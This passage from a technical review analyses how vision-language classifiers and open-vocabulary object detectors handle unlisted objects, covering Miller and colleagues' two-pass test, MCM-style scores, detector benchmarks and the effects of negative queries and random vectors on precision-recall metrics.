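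Sigmoid scores do not rise in this way, and SigLIP is the one classifier that separates open-set errors much better than closed-set ones. Its 50,000 open-set errors are the 12,149 old mistakes, with the same scores as before, and 37,851 runners-up. Since AuROC is an average over the errors, it works out to about 84.5% for the runners-up alone. Miller and colleagues take the result as a sign that the sigmoid is a weak indicator of ordinary mistakes, which seems right, but it doesn't make SigLIP good at rejecting unlisted objects.

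### Do better classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found that conventional classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are better at open-set recognition. Miller and colleagues report that this correlation appears to hold for their six classifiers. Ranking the six by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by AuPR.

However, about 4 points of LanguageBind's 9-point lead over CLIP in AuPR come from its higher accuracy alone, because a more accurate classifier has more true positives, which raises AuPR. The binormal line for CLIP gives an AuPR of 71.7%, almost the published value. Giving CLIP as many true positives as LanguageBind, without changing the distribution of any scores, raises this to about 75.8%.

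This effect does not influence AuROC, which still tends to rise with accuracy, from 79.7% for CLIP to 83.9% for LanguageBind. The order is less consistent, since CoCa is more accurate than CLIP but has a lower AuROC, and SigLIP is over ten points more accurate than ALIGN but has the same AuROC. With entropy as the score, the AuROCs of the five classifiers that have an entropy score follow the order of their accuracy. I think the correlation is real but modest, though six models of different sizes and training data are not much evidence. It also does not hold at strict thresholds, where ALIGN keeps more correct labels than the much more accurate ImageBind.

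*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* provides a clearer counterexample. Training a linear layer on the image features of the large CLIP model raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. With softmax as the score, the share of unknown images accepted at 95% recall also rose, from 38% to 54%. With energy as the score, the same trained model accepted 29%. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a particular score will be better at rejecting unknown images.

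### Why other papers report much higher scores

That 2022 paper introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), and its results look far better than Miller and colleagues'. When the list was the 1,000 ImageNet names, MCM averaged an AuROC of 90.8% with a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16) and 91.5% with a large one. The paper defines unknown images relative to the list, as Miller and colleagues do.

MCM is the highest softmax value, but it divides the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ of 1 where CLIP's usual scale factor of 100 amounts to a temperature of 0.01. The differences between cosines are small, so for $K$ names with an average similarity $\bar{s}$, the score is approximately

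$$\ln S_{\text{MCM}} \approx (s_k - \bar{s}) - \ln K$$

At the usual scale, softmax mainly measures how far the top-scoring name is above the next-highest scores, whereas MCM measures how far it is above the average name. Without softmax, average AuROC on the ImageNet list dropped from 90.8% to 83.6%, which agrees with Miller and colleagues' finding about the raw cosine. On short, specialised lists of cars, foods or pets, the raw cosine did about as well as MCM.

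The unknown images came from subsets of iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. Most of these images are easier to reject than a photo of a husky would be if the list contained a hundred other dog breeds. With a list of car models, MCM accepted only 0.08% of the same unknown images at 95% recall, since forests and brick walls look nothing like cars.

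Successors to MCM have raised the scores on these four collections close to the maximum. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CoEvo and compares it with earlier ones on the same CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder. The paper also reports results on a separate benchmark that groups unknown classes by whether they are near to or far from ImageNet's classes.

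| Method | AuROC, usual four collections | AuROC, far | AuROC, near | Near unknowns accepted at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.8% | 84.8% | 60.1% | 79% |
| NegLabel | 94.2% | 94.9% | 75.2% | 69% |
| AdaNeg | 96.7% | 96.4% | 76.7% | 68% |
| CoEvo | 98.0% | 96.5% | 75.4% | 65% |

NegLabel adds about 10,000 negative queries to the list, and the two later methods also collect example images while the test runs. From NegLabel to CoEvo, AuROC rose by almost four points on the usual collections but only 0.2 points on near unknowns. At 95% recall, the newest method in the table still accepts about two thirds of near unknowns, close to the share Miller and colleagues found for plain softmax on their own test.

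The MCM row is the best evidence on distance, because AuROC drops by 25 points while the encoder, the list and the score stay the same. That drop is large enough to account for the whole gap between the two studies. CLIP had an AuROC of 79.7% in the two-pass test and 90.8% with MCM, but the first figure counts only correctly labelled images as positives and the second counts all known images. If CLIP's closed-set errors score about as high as its open-set errors, a mislabelled known image outscores an open-set error about half the time. Counting all known images would then give the two-pass test an AuROC of about 0.62 × 79.7 + 0.38 × 50, or 68%, which would make the gap about 22 points instead of 11.

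Distance may not be the only cause. Miller and colleagues used a weaker CLIP encoder, and some of the answers they counted as errors correctly name a second object in the picture. The choice of image collection also matters, since MCM scores 91% on the usual four collections but only 85% on the benchmark's far unknowns.

Distance depends on the length of the list as well as on how alike two animals look. The MCM paper reports an AuROC of 98.7% on a test with ten listed classes and 20 similar unlisted ones, such as dogs against wolves. Most unlisted things have no close match among ten names, but they usually have one among 1,000.

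*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) also reports higher AuROCs on two far collections (96.7% and 93.7%) than on a near one, NINCO (84.2%). On NINCO, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images also accepts 61% of the unknown ones. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) improves on NegLabel's average over the usual four collections by only 0.2 points, from 94.8% to 95.0%. Scores on those collections are already so high that they are a poor guide to how a new method would handle an unlisted zebra when "horse" is on the list.

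CoEvo's results also depend on the mix of test images, because it learns from earlier ones in the stream. With equal numbers of ImageNet and SUN images, it accepted 5% of the unknowns at 95% recall. This rose to 15% with a hundred known images for every unknown one, and to 17% with the opposite ratio. If the scoring method stayed fixed during testing, the mix would not affect this share, apart from sampling noise. For uses where unknown objects are rare, such a method needs to be tested on a stream where they are also rare.

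### What the newest tests add

*Open Horizons*, from December 2025, takes its known and unknown images from the same dataset, which brings it closer to Miller and colleagues' question in one respect. Bhatti and colleagues also tested two conventional image encoders, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. With the threshold set to reject 95% of the unknown images, these two kept less than 16% of the known images, while CLIP kept 48% to 62%, depending on the scoring method.

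This suggests that CLIP's image features are a good basis for rejection, but that rejection still involves a substantial trade-off even with only six known classes. The evidence is limited because it comes from a course project with a single split of ten classes, the CLIP encoder dates from 2021, and the classifier has fixed classes instead of a list of names.

OODConceptBench (Luo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 37 models released between 2021 and 2025 on images of concepts such as new products, fictional things and unusual viewpoints, and separately on a harder subset. The table shows how often the similarity between an image and its own concept passed the model's threshold.

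| Release year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 9 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Recognised, all images | 61.6% | 73.6% | 62.9% | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| Recognised, harder subset | 22.8% | 48.4% | 41.1% | 51.4% | 52.4% |

The yearly averages do not rise steadily, but they are rough. The 2023 group includes two very weak models, with rates of 1.3% and 25.1% on the full set. Leaving them out raises that year's averages to about 70% and 46%, which removes most of the dip. The 2021 average on the harder subset is low partly because of how Luo and colleagues selected the images. They chose images that one of OpenAI's CLIP models rated as having low similarity to the assigned concept, and all five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP.

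SigLIP 2, from 2025, recognised 72.5% of the concepts on average, against 66.6% for the original SigLIP, and it did better in all seven categories of the harder subset. So newer training can help a model match a picture to a supplied name.

The benchmark measures only how well a classifier recognises named concepts, which is a different ability from rejecting unlisted ones. The side test with pet photographs, which uses the benchmark images as unknowns, comes closer to measuring rejection. Its AuROC was 83.0% with the pets as the known images, 73.8% with STL-10 and 39.5%, worse than chance, with CIFAR-100. The unknown images and their average confidence (0.263) were the same each time, so these differences come from the known images.

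These results don't include a rejection rate for SigLIP 2, and Tang and colleagues still used CLIP encoders to compare methods. Anyone choosing a newer classifier can measure its rejection rate with the two-pass test, using the code that Miller and colleagues published.

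## Test results for object detectors

Miller and colleagues ran the two-pass test on seven open-vocabulary detectors, using 4,952 COCO pictures and a list of 80 class names. The confidence score is the highest softmax value for OVR-CNN, RegionCLIP and ViLD, and the highest sigmoid value for the other four.

| Detector | AuPR | P@95R | R@95P | Mean average precision | True positives | Open-set errors |
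|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 79.8% | 21.9% | 48.5% | 40.6 | 14,751 | 112,923 |
| OV-DETR | 75.8% | 5.9% | 47.3% | 43.0 | 15,818 | 1,485,600 |
| OVR-CNN | 75.4% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 34.7 | 13,544 | 190,146 |
| RegionCLIP | 73.1% | 9.9% | 39.4% | 44.6 | 15,741 | 493,940 |
| Detic | 72.6% | 8.1% | 42.2% | 39.1 | 14,670 | 495,200 |
| CORA | 67.2% | 8.1% | 24.7% | 31.6 | 13,763 | 495,200 |
| ViLD | 60.1% | 7.5% | 15.4% | 46.4 | 16,011 | 1,485,600 |

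If the threshold is low enough to keep 95% of the correct boxes, about one in five accepted boxes is correct for VLDet, and one in 17 for OV-DETR. If it is high enough for 95% precision, every detector loses more than half of its correct boxes.

The second loss is worse than it looks, because recall here is measured only over boxes that were correct in the first pass. Those true positives are 37% to 44% of the 36,781 objects that COCO's annotators labelled in these pictures. VLDet's recall of 48.5% is therefore about 7,150 boxes, or 19% of the labelled objects.

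### What the error counts depend on

The counts in the last column are a poor way to rank the detectors, even though they differ by a factor of 13. Miller and colleagues set no minimum score, so the counts include boxes that score too low for any user to accept. The counts also seem to reflect output limits of 100 boxes per picture for Detic and CORA, and 300 for ViLD and OV-DETR. RegionCLIP made 99.7 errors per picture, perhaps because it also has a limit of 100 and a few pictures did not reach it.

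Such limits are common. Thakur and Singhal, for example, keep at most 100 boxes in their tests. Miller and colleagues don't mention any limits, so this is an inference from the numbers. A reader could check it in the configuration file or script they name for each detector.

A fairer comparison uses only the errors that pass a threshold. The last two columns below follow from the published precision and recall.

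| Detector | Open-set errors per picture, no threshold | At 95% recall | At 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 23 | 10 | 0.08 |
| OVR-CNN | 38 | 17 | 0.06 |
| RegionCLIP | 99.7 | 27 | 0.07 |
| CORA | 100 | 30 | 0.04 |
| Detic | 100 | 32 | 0.07 |
| ViLD | 300 | 38 | 0.03 |
| OV-DETR | 300 | 48 | 0.08 |

At 95% recall, VLDet and OV-DETR differ by a factor of 5, down from 13. The averages in this column are well below the suspected limits, so a higher limit would mostly add boxes that the threshold rejects. For comparison, each detector returns about three correct boxes per picture at this threshold.

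AuROC, which rises with extra low-scoring boxes, is highest for OV-DETR (97.4%) and lowest for VLDet (92.8%), which has the best AuPR.

Open-set errors also outnumber closed-set errors in this test, by 1.8 to 1 for VLDet and by 11.7 to 1 for ViLD. But for all seven detectors, the threshold at 95% recall rejects a larger share of the open-set errors than of the closed-set errors. ViLD accepts 13% of its open-set errors and 31% of its closed-set errors. As with the classifiers, precision is low at high recall because there are many open-set errors, not because their scores are unusually high.

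### Correct boxes with low scores

The precision-recall curves of classifiers and detectors have different shapes. Compare the best classifier in the study with the best detector and with OV-DETR:

| Model | Correct predictions kept at 95% precision | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| LanguageBind (classifier) | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| VLDet (detector) | 48.5% | 21.9% |
| OV-DETR (detector) | 47.3% | 5.9% |

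LanguageBind gives some open-set errors very high scores, which lowers precision even among its most confident predictions. Open-set errors are much rarer among VLDet's most confident boxes. At its strict threshold, VLDet keeps nearly half of the correct boxes and only about 380 open-set errors, or one for every 13 pictures.

Many correct boxes have low scores, perhaps because the object is small or partly hidden, and they are mixed with many false ones. Raising VLDet's recall from 48.5% to 95% therefore increases the number of errors from 380 to about 50,000. For OV-DETR, a similar increase in recall raises the number of errors from about 390 to 240,000.

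Miller and colleagues attribute this to underconfidence in true positives, but precision also depends on the number of open-set errors per true positive. VLDet makes almost eight, whereas LanguageBind makes 1.3. If VLDet had LanguageBind's ratio and its own score distributions stayed the same, its precision at 95% recall would be about 63% instead of 21.9%. So the table does not show that detectors are worse than classifiers at separating true positives from open-set errors.

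The shape of the curve affects how useful a detector is for the horse camera. A biologist who needs only some reliable sightings can use a strict threshold and get few false labels, but one who needs to find nearly every horse will have to check many false boxes by hand.

Changing the confidence score is riskier for detectors than for classifiers. Entropy helped the classifiers slightly, but on RegionCLIP it cut AuPR from 73.1% to 35.4%, and on OVR-CNN from 75.4% to 63.2%. The background entry may be responsible, because if the entropy calculation includes it, a region that matches "background" almost perfectly looks as certain as one that matches "horse" equally well. The raw cosine did slightly better than softmax on these two detectors, but on ViLD it cut AuPR from 60.1% to 33.1%.

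### Accuracy is no guide to rejection

ViLD has the best mean average precision of the seven detectors and the worst AuPR. VLDet has the best AuPR and ranks fourth in mean average precision. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.07, so among these detectors, accuracy does not predict how well a detector handles unlisted objects. Seven detectors are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

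Part of the reason may be that mean average precision ranks the boxes for each class separately before averaging over classes, while the open-set test applies a single threshold to all classes. A detector can therefore have a high mean average precision even if a score of 0.4 is high for "horse" and low for "car", but the open-set test penalises scores that are not comparable across classes.

Miller and colleagues ran ViLD from a demonstration notebook after switching on softmax scoring, and its AuPR might differ with another setting. ViLD also had a larger image encoder than the other six, which could account for some of its accuracy.

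### Asking newer detectors for absent objects

Researchers usually test newer open-vocabulary detectors on sets that contain only listed objects. In *NegAS*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) describe getting such detectors to reject unlisted objects as a largely unexplored problem, and they test a remedy on YOLO-World and Grounding DINO. Much of the other evidence comes from queries for absent categories.

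In their pilot, Thakur and Singhal gave OWL-ViT 17,947 queries for classes absent from the picture, using 193 wordings for 30 classes. OWL-ViT returned at least one box for 649 of these queries (3.6%), and 1,186 boxes in total. Users normally ask for many things at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. On average, 28 of the 30 classes were absent from each picture, so querying each absent class once would give about one false alarm per picture at this rate.

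The wording affected which pictures produced false boxes. For 6.2% of the pairs of a picture and an absent class, averaged over classes, some wordings produced a box and others did not. A user who tests only "bicycle" therefore doesn't know how often "bike" will produce false boxes. The pilot covers only 100 pictures and one small, older detector, and some of the boxes may mark objects that were present but unlabelled.

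The same paper allows a rough comparison with Grounding DINO. Thakur and Singhal first asked for each class only in pictures that contained it, then in all pictures. The figures are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, using the standard name for each class.

| Detector | Only pictures with the class | All pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (tiny version) | 83.3 | 59.0 |
| OWL-ViT | 62.3 | 50.1 |

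Pictures without a class contain no correct boxes for it, so adding them lowers average precision only if the detector draws false boxes there that outrank correct ones. Grounding DINO loses 24 points and OWL-ViT loses 12, so most of Grounding DINO's lead in the first column disappears when the detectors must also recognise that an object is absent. The sets of pictures may not match exactly, but the difference is large.

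Training may explain some of this. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) notes that models built to locate a described object, such as Grounding DINO, treat the object as present and have trouble rejecting descriptions of absent objects.

SAM 3, a model from Meta, finds and outlines everything in a picture that matches a short phrase (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A separate component estimates whether the phrase applies to the picture at all. The software multiplies this presence score by the score of each candidate object, so a low presence score suppresses every candidate. The paper's benchmark includes "hard negatives", phrases that do not apply to the picture but could easily mislead a model, as "horse" might for a picture of a zebra.

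One of their measures is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for whole pictures, which compares the model's decisions about presence with the truth. It is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance. If a test has equally many present and absent phrases, and the model is right on a share $a$ of the present ones and $b$ of the absent ones, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{a + b - 1}{\sqrt{1 - (a-b)^2}}$$

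The last column below shows what each published value would mean in such a test if $a$ and $b$ were equal.

| Model | Average MCC | Equivalent share of right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (tiny version) | 0.12 | 56% |
| LLMDet (large version) | 0.17 | 58.5% |
| OWLv2 | 0.23 | 61.5% |
| SAM 3 | 0.76 | 88% |

The averages cover several collections, including driving scenes from BDD100k and robot footage from DROID, so the older detectors' weakness is not limited to tidy web photographs. A low MCC can result mostly from accepting absent objects or mostly from missing present ones. A model that accepted 95% of the present phrases and 88% of the absent ones would score 0.13, as would a model that accepted only 12% of the present phrases and 5% of the absent ones.

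SAM 3 has an advantage in this comparison because the same team built the benchmark and trained the model on a large collection with hard negatives. Still, the very large gap suggests that training on phrases for absent objects helps. The test does not measure how SAM 3 would perform if it had to choose among several names for the same animal. If the user asks for "horse", "cow" and "car" separately, each query is another chance for a false match.

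### Removing a part from a picture

Pictures with and without an object often differ in other ways. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, avoided this by editing 118 pictures to remove one part of a familiar object, such as the engines of an aeroplane. They then asked detectors to find that part in both the original and edited pictures.

The tests covered two detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, at a default threshold and at a lower one chosen to find more of the parts in the original pictures.

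| Detector and threshold | Part found in the original | Part correctly not found after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, default | 47.4% | 83.8% |
| OWLv2, lower | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE, default | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE, lower | 69.5% | 54.2% |

At its default threshold, YOLOE does well in the right-hand column mainly because it returns almost no boxes. OWLv2 shows the same trade-off as in the COCO test. At its default threshold, it misses more than half of the visible parts, and when the threshold is low enough to find four fifths of them, it also reports the missing part in 58.5% of the edited pictures.

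Guo and colleagues suggest that similar things become hard to separate at low thresholds. In one picture, they had removed the drain holes from a drinking fountain, and OWLv2 put a "drain holes" box around the water outlet with a score of 0.2. This is the same kind of open-set error as calling a zebra a horse. YOLOE also found only about 70% of the parts in the original pictures, even with a threshold of 0.01, so it may not have learned what some of the names mean.

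With 118 pictures, percentages near 50% have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Guo and colleagues present their collection as evidence that a problem exists, not as a ranking. They also tested ten large models that answer in words on the same questions. These models recognised at least 93% of the parts in the original pictures and correctly reported between 44% and 75% of the removed parts as not visible. They did better than OWLv2 at its lower threshold on both measures but were still far from reliable.

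A low threshold can be the right choice when a missed object would be worse than a false box. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) uses OWLv2 to collect pictures that do not contain a given object, and then tests whether question-answering models report the object anyway. *DASH* sets the threshold very low and discards every picture that OWLv2 flags. This loses some usable pictures but reduces the risk of marking a model wrong for reporting an object that is there.

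### When a false box is not an open-set error

Many tests of newer detectors report false positives without separating their causes. For example, *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on 3,592 aerial pictures with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes.

| Detector | True positives | False positives | Share of boxes that are correct | Share of labelled objects found |
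|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 21,408 | 47,058 | 31% | 24.7% |
| LLMDet | 6,308 | 8,009 | 44% | 7.3% |
| YOLOE | 1,767 | 3,045 | 37% | 2.0% |
| YOLO-World | 1,269 | 1,744 | 42% | 1.5% |
| Grounding DINO, all 80 names | 218 | 1,748 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Grounding DINO, only the names present | 2,650 | 1,151 | 70% | 3.1% |

OWLv2 returns more than two false boxes for every correct one but, as in any one-pass test, not all of its 47,058 false boxes are open-set errors. The list of 80 names contains "vehicle", "small car" and "passenger car", so a box can have a reasonable name and still count as false. The paper does not state whether OWLv2 received all the names or only those present in each picture, which affects the likely mix of errors. The study's "69% false positive rate" for OWLv2 is the share of its boxes that are false, not the share of open-set errors that pass a threshold.

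The two Grounding DINO rows are a better test of how absent names affect results, because they use the same pictures and detector. When Tsourveloudis removed the names of absent classes from the list, false positives fell by a third, but true positives rose twelvefold. So the absent names mainly made Grounding DINO lose correct boxes. Tsourveloudis attributes this to the long list spreading the model's attention over too many similar names. A fixed threshold could have the same effect if a longer list lowers all the scores, and the published counts aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

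In this study, Grounding DINO was among the detectors that returned the fewest boxes. By contrast, *SpurLens* (2025), which uses detectors to look for misleading cues in pictures, reports that Grounding DINO drew many false boxes with fairly high scores on everyday photographs, while YOLO-World often missed things and OWLv2 was in between. Tsourveloudis used aerial pictures, which look unlike most training photographs, and kept only boxes that scored at least 0.35. A detector that returns few boxes in one test may therefore return many with a different threshold or kind of picture.

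In road scenes, overlooking an obstacle can be as dangerous as mislabelling it. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors overlook objects in 179 pictures from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with toys, animals and other obstacles on the road. Each picture had one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels. The detectors received a vague request instead of a list of classes, and the experimenters kept boxes with scores of at least 0.1.

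| Request | Missed by Grounding DINO | Its other boxes | Missed by YOLO-World | Its other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 1,888 | 157 | 0 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 2,033 | 46 | 197 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 1,562 | 170 | 1 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 2,400 | 139 | 71 |

Grounding DINO missed 9% of the obstacles with its best request in this table, and YOLO-World missed 26% with its best. A conventional detector with fixed classes missed 79%. Small changes in wording made a big difference, even when a person would treat the requests as the same.

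The "other boxes" are not evidence of open-set errors. The first request was for "object", so a box around a parked car or a traffic sign is a correct answer. Some obstacles in these pictures also have no label. Because the request is so general, finding an obstacle does not show that the detector would name it correctly. For example, with the request "object", a box around a concrete block on the road counts as a success. With the list car, pedestrian and plastic bag, the same detector might label the block "plastic bag", and a vehicle might then drive into it. Mütze and colleagues did not test for this kind of mislabelling.

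Mütze and colleagues tested whether strange objects are harder to detect than ordinary ones. They used an image generator to replace the real obstacles with mixtures of up to four random nouns, which gave 3,539 usable pictures. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 16% of the generated objects, compared with 14% of the real obstacles. With the prompt "object on the street", YOLO-World missed 49% of the generated objects, compared with 26% of the real obstacles. In some scenes the detectors missed objects almost regardless of what the generator put there, while in most scenes they missed none. Mütze and colleagues concluded that an object's position mattered more than what it was. A road test that tries many kinds of obstacle in only a few places could therefore give a misleadingly good or bad result.

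## Changing the list: more class names and negative queries

If the model mislabels zebras because "zebra" is missing from the list, the obvious remedy is to add it, along with every other object that might turn up. This takes little computing time, since software can embed tens of thousands of words in a few minutes. But each new name is also another wrong label that the model could give to pictures it already labels correctly.

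### Listing everything

Miller and colleagues tried this on ImageNet by adding names from WordNet to the list of 1,000. They chose entries that share a grandparent, but not a parent, with an ImageNet class in WordNet's hierarchy, so that the new classes would be related to the existing ones without being too close. They repeated the test with ten random seeds. As the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at separating true positives from open-set errors.

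Accuracy was almost certain to fall in this test, because the pictures still came from the original 1,000 classes and an added name was almost never the right answer. It could turn a correct label into a wrong one, or replace one mistake with another. Open-set performance fell partly for the same reason. The added names counted as ordinary labels, so the second pass still produced 50,000 open-set errors, while the first produced fewer true positives.

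The experiment therefore measures the harm a long list does but not the benefit. A user adds "zebra" because zebras walk past the camera, and the classifier can then label those pictures correctly. Miller and colleagues conclude that listing an entire vocabulary of nouns may not be a feasible way around the open-set problem. That seems right, because most of those nouns will never match anything in front of the camera, and each is another possible wrong answer.

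Ren and colleagues measured how much a longer list of class names worsens CLIP's classification. They used CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five related classes. They first had CLIP classify the pictures in each group with only that group's five names on the list, then added the names of the other groups step by step.

| Model | Accuracy with the group's own five names | Average accuracy as the other names are added |
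|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-101) | 68.3% | 54.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 78.0% | 68.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 79.7% | 72.0% |
| SLIP (ViT-B/16), a variant of CLIP | 63.9% | 50.4% |

The last column averages over all the longer lists, so accuracy with all 100 names is even lower. The drop in accuracy also varies a lot between groups. For CLIP ViT-B/32, it averaged 21 points for medium-sized mammals but only half a point for flowers. The model's accuracy on insects fell from 81.2% with five names to 57.0% with 100.

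The longer list is better only if enough pictures show something other than the five insects. We assume the model would label 65% of the non-insect pictures correctly if the names of their subjects were on the list. The list of 100 then gives more correct labels than the list of five only if more than about 27% of pictures show something other than the five insects.

Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to text embeddings that lie too close together, so that the right name scores little or no higher than the others. They suggest that spreading the embeddings more evenly would help, but their results are mixed. SLIP's text embeddings are much more evenly spread than CLIP's, but SLIP lost 13.5 points where CLIP with the same type of image encoder lost 7.7. SLIP had less training data, which may explain the difference.

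A few badly chosen names can lower accuracy more than a hundred ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues searched WordNet for the three nouns that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" cut it by 52.7 points. Some of these errors are arguably correct answers, since Equidae is the family that includes horses, and every CIFAR picture is a bitmap. Another problem with listing everything, then, is that a large vocabulary contains many words that are true of a picture but useless to the person asking.

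Adding the right name also doesn't guarantee that the model will match images to it. Luo and colleagues tested 37 models. None matched more than 79.8% of the images in the full benchmark to the assigned concept, or more than 59.6% in the harder subset.

### Names to report and names to reject

A user can also add names without wanting them reported. Suppose the biologist's list is "horse", "cow" and "car", and she adds "zebra", "donkey" and "deer". When one of the added names is the best match, the system can report that name or report "unknown". The best match is the same either way, but the biologist sees a different label.

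| Photograph and best match | All names reported | Extra names used only to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, matched to "deer" | Correct label | Correct rejection |
| Deer, matched to "donkey" | Wrong label | Correct rejection |
| Deer, matched to "horse" | Wrong label | Open-set error |
| Horse, matched to "donkey" | Wrong label | Horse lost |

A negative query is an extra class name that leads to rejection when it is the best match. Confusing a deer with a donkey no longer matters if both names are negative queries. A negative query doesn't have to describe an unknown object correctly, as long as it matches the object better than the listed names do and doesn't match known objects too well. If Miller and colleagues had used their WordNet names as negative queries, accuracy would have dropped by the same amount, but every open-set error that assigned an added name would have become a rejection.

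### Random words

A negative query doesn't even have to be a real word. Miller and colleagues generated random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", and used them as follows:

1. Pass $M$ strings through the text encoder to get $M$ negative embeddings.
2. Add these to the $N$ embeddings of the class names.
3. Compute the similarity between the picture and all $N + M$ embeddings.
4. If a class name has the highest similarity, report it with its confidence score. If a negative embedding does, reject the picture as unknown.

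With $s_i$ for the similarities to the class names and $s^n_j$ for those to the negative embeddings, the system accepts a label when

$$\max_i s_i > \max_j s^n_j$$

This is a threshold that varies with the photograph, so an equal rise in the photograph's similarity to every text doesn't change the result, as it could with a fixed threshold on the raw cosine.

The table shows ImageNet results without and with 2,500 random words, in that order in each pair. The last column is calculated from the published recall at 95% precision.

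| Classifier | Accuracy | Open-set errors | AuPR | Correct labels kept at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% / 57.3% | 50,000 / 35,092 | 71.5% / 72.8% | 1,055 / 460 |
| ALIGN | 65.2% / 61.2% | 50,000 / 37,738 | 74.7% / 74.6% | 2,710 / 2,720 |
| CoCa | 63.4% / 58.2% | 50,000 / 34,360 | 71.7% / 75.9% | 1,080 / 1,750 |
| ImageBind | 76.8% / 68.4% | 50,000 / 22,872 | 79.1% / 84.6% | 1,920 / 2,840 |
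| SigLIP | 75.7% / 69.0% | 50,000 / 26,110 | 76.2% / 78.8% | 830 / 830 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% / 69.1% | 50,000 / 21,230 | 80.7% / 85.4% | 4,120 / 4,040 |

ImageBind makes fewer than half as many open-set errors, but it also loses 4,226 correct labels. If a lost label and a false label are equally bad, and no further threshold applies, the change is worthwhile only when more than 12% to 14% of pictures show unlisted objects, depending on which of the six classifiers is used.

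But a user can already trade correct labels for fewer errors by raising the threshold, so adding the words is worthwhile only if it works better than that. For CLIP, it works worse. At the threshold for 95% recall, CLIP keeps about 29,470 correct labels and makes about 34,300 errors. With the 2,500 words, it keeps fewer correct labels (28,657) and makes more errors (35,092). The threshold also beats the words on both counts for ALIGN.

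CLIP's AuPR rises anyway because recall is calculated only over the true positives that remain after the negative queries are added. The true positives they remove tend to have low scores, so removing them cuts off the low-precision end of the curve. If we cut CLIP's original curve at the same number of correct labels, its average precision up to that point is about 74%, slightly better than the 72.8% with negative queries. The same correction for ImageBind gives about 82.5%, so roughly two of its 5.5 points of improvement are real.

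Miller and colleagues looked at which errors disappeared when they added 500 words. For CLIP and ALIGN, they were mostly "easy" errors that already had low confidence, while for ImageBind they included some very confident ones. Easy errors naturally go first because several names have similar top scores, so a random string can outscore them more easily, but a confidence threshold would have caught these errors too. To remove a confident error, a random string has to outscore a listed name that already scores well above hundreds of others.

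This explains why CLIP's recall at 95% precision doesn't improve, but not why it falls from 3.4% to 1.6%. The negative queries probably also enter the softmax denominator and reorder the most confident predictions. Only about 56 errors passed the strict threshold to begin with, so a small reordering has a large effect.

SigLIP's sigmoid scores don't change when the list does, and it keeps about 830 correct labels at 95% precision in all four tests with negative queries. Of its two published recall values without negative queries, 2.2% is probably the right one, because it also corresponds to about 830 correct labels. The other value, 5.2%, would mean that the count fell from 1,970 to 830 after only 500 words were added and then stopped changing.

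Miller and colleagues also tried negative queries made without the text encoder, using random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the class-name embeddings. For CoCa and LanguageBind, 2,500 of these vectors removed fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 errors. For SigLIP, they reduced errors to 2,258 but also reduced accuracy to 21.1%. SigLIP's AuPR rose to 90.1%, the highest of any classifier in the study.

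### A perfect score with almost nothing left

The seven detectors responded even less consistently. The table shows three of them on COCO.

| Detector and added queries | AuPR | Mean average precision | True positives | Open-set errors | Correct boxes kept at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV-DETR, none | 75.8% | 43.0 | 15,818 | 1,485,600 | 7,480 |
| OV-DETR, 100 words | 84.7% | 40.1 | 13,433 | 239,118 | 7,480 |
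| OV-DETR, 100 vectors | 81.0% | 42.6 | 14,699 | 356,380 | 7,480 |
| ViLD, none | 60.1% | 46.4 | 16,011 | 1,485,600 | 2,470 |
| ViLD, 100 words | 55.0% | 47.3 | 15,772 | 1,088,725 | 1,620 |
| Detic, none | 72.6% | 39.1 | 14,670 | 495,200 | 6,190 |
| Detic, 100 words | 74.5% | 38.8 | 14,287 | 265,373 | 6,210 |
| Detic, 5 vectors | 93.4% | 30.6 | 10,070 | 6,346 | 6,220 |
| Detic, 100 vectors | 100% | 0.7 | 371 | 0 | 371 |

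With 100 random vectors, Detic scores 100% on AuPR, P@95R and R@95P, but it keeps only 371 of its 14,670 true positives. The scores are perfect because they are calculated only on the remaining boxes, none of which is an open-set error.

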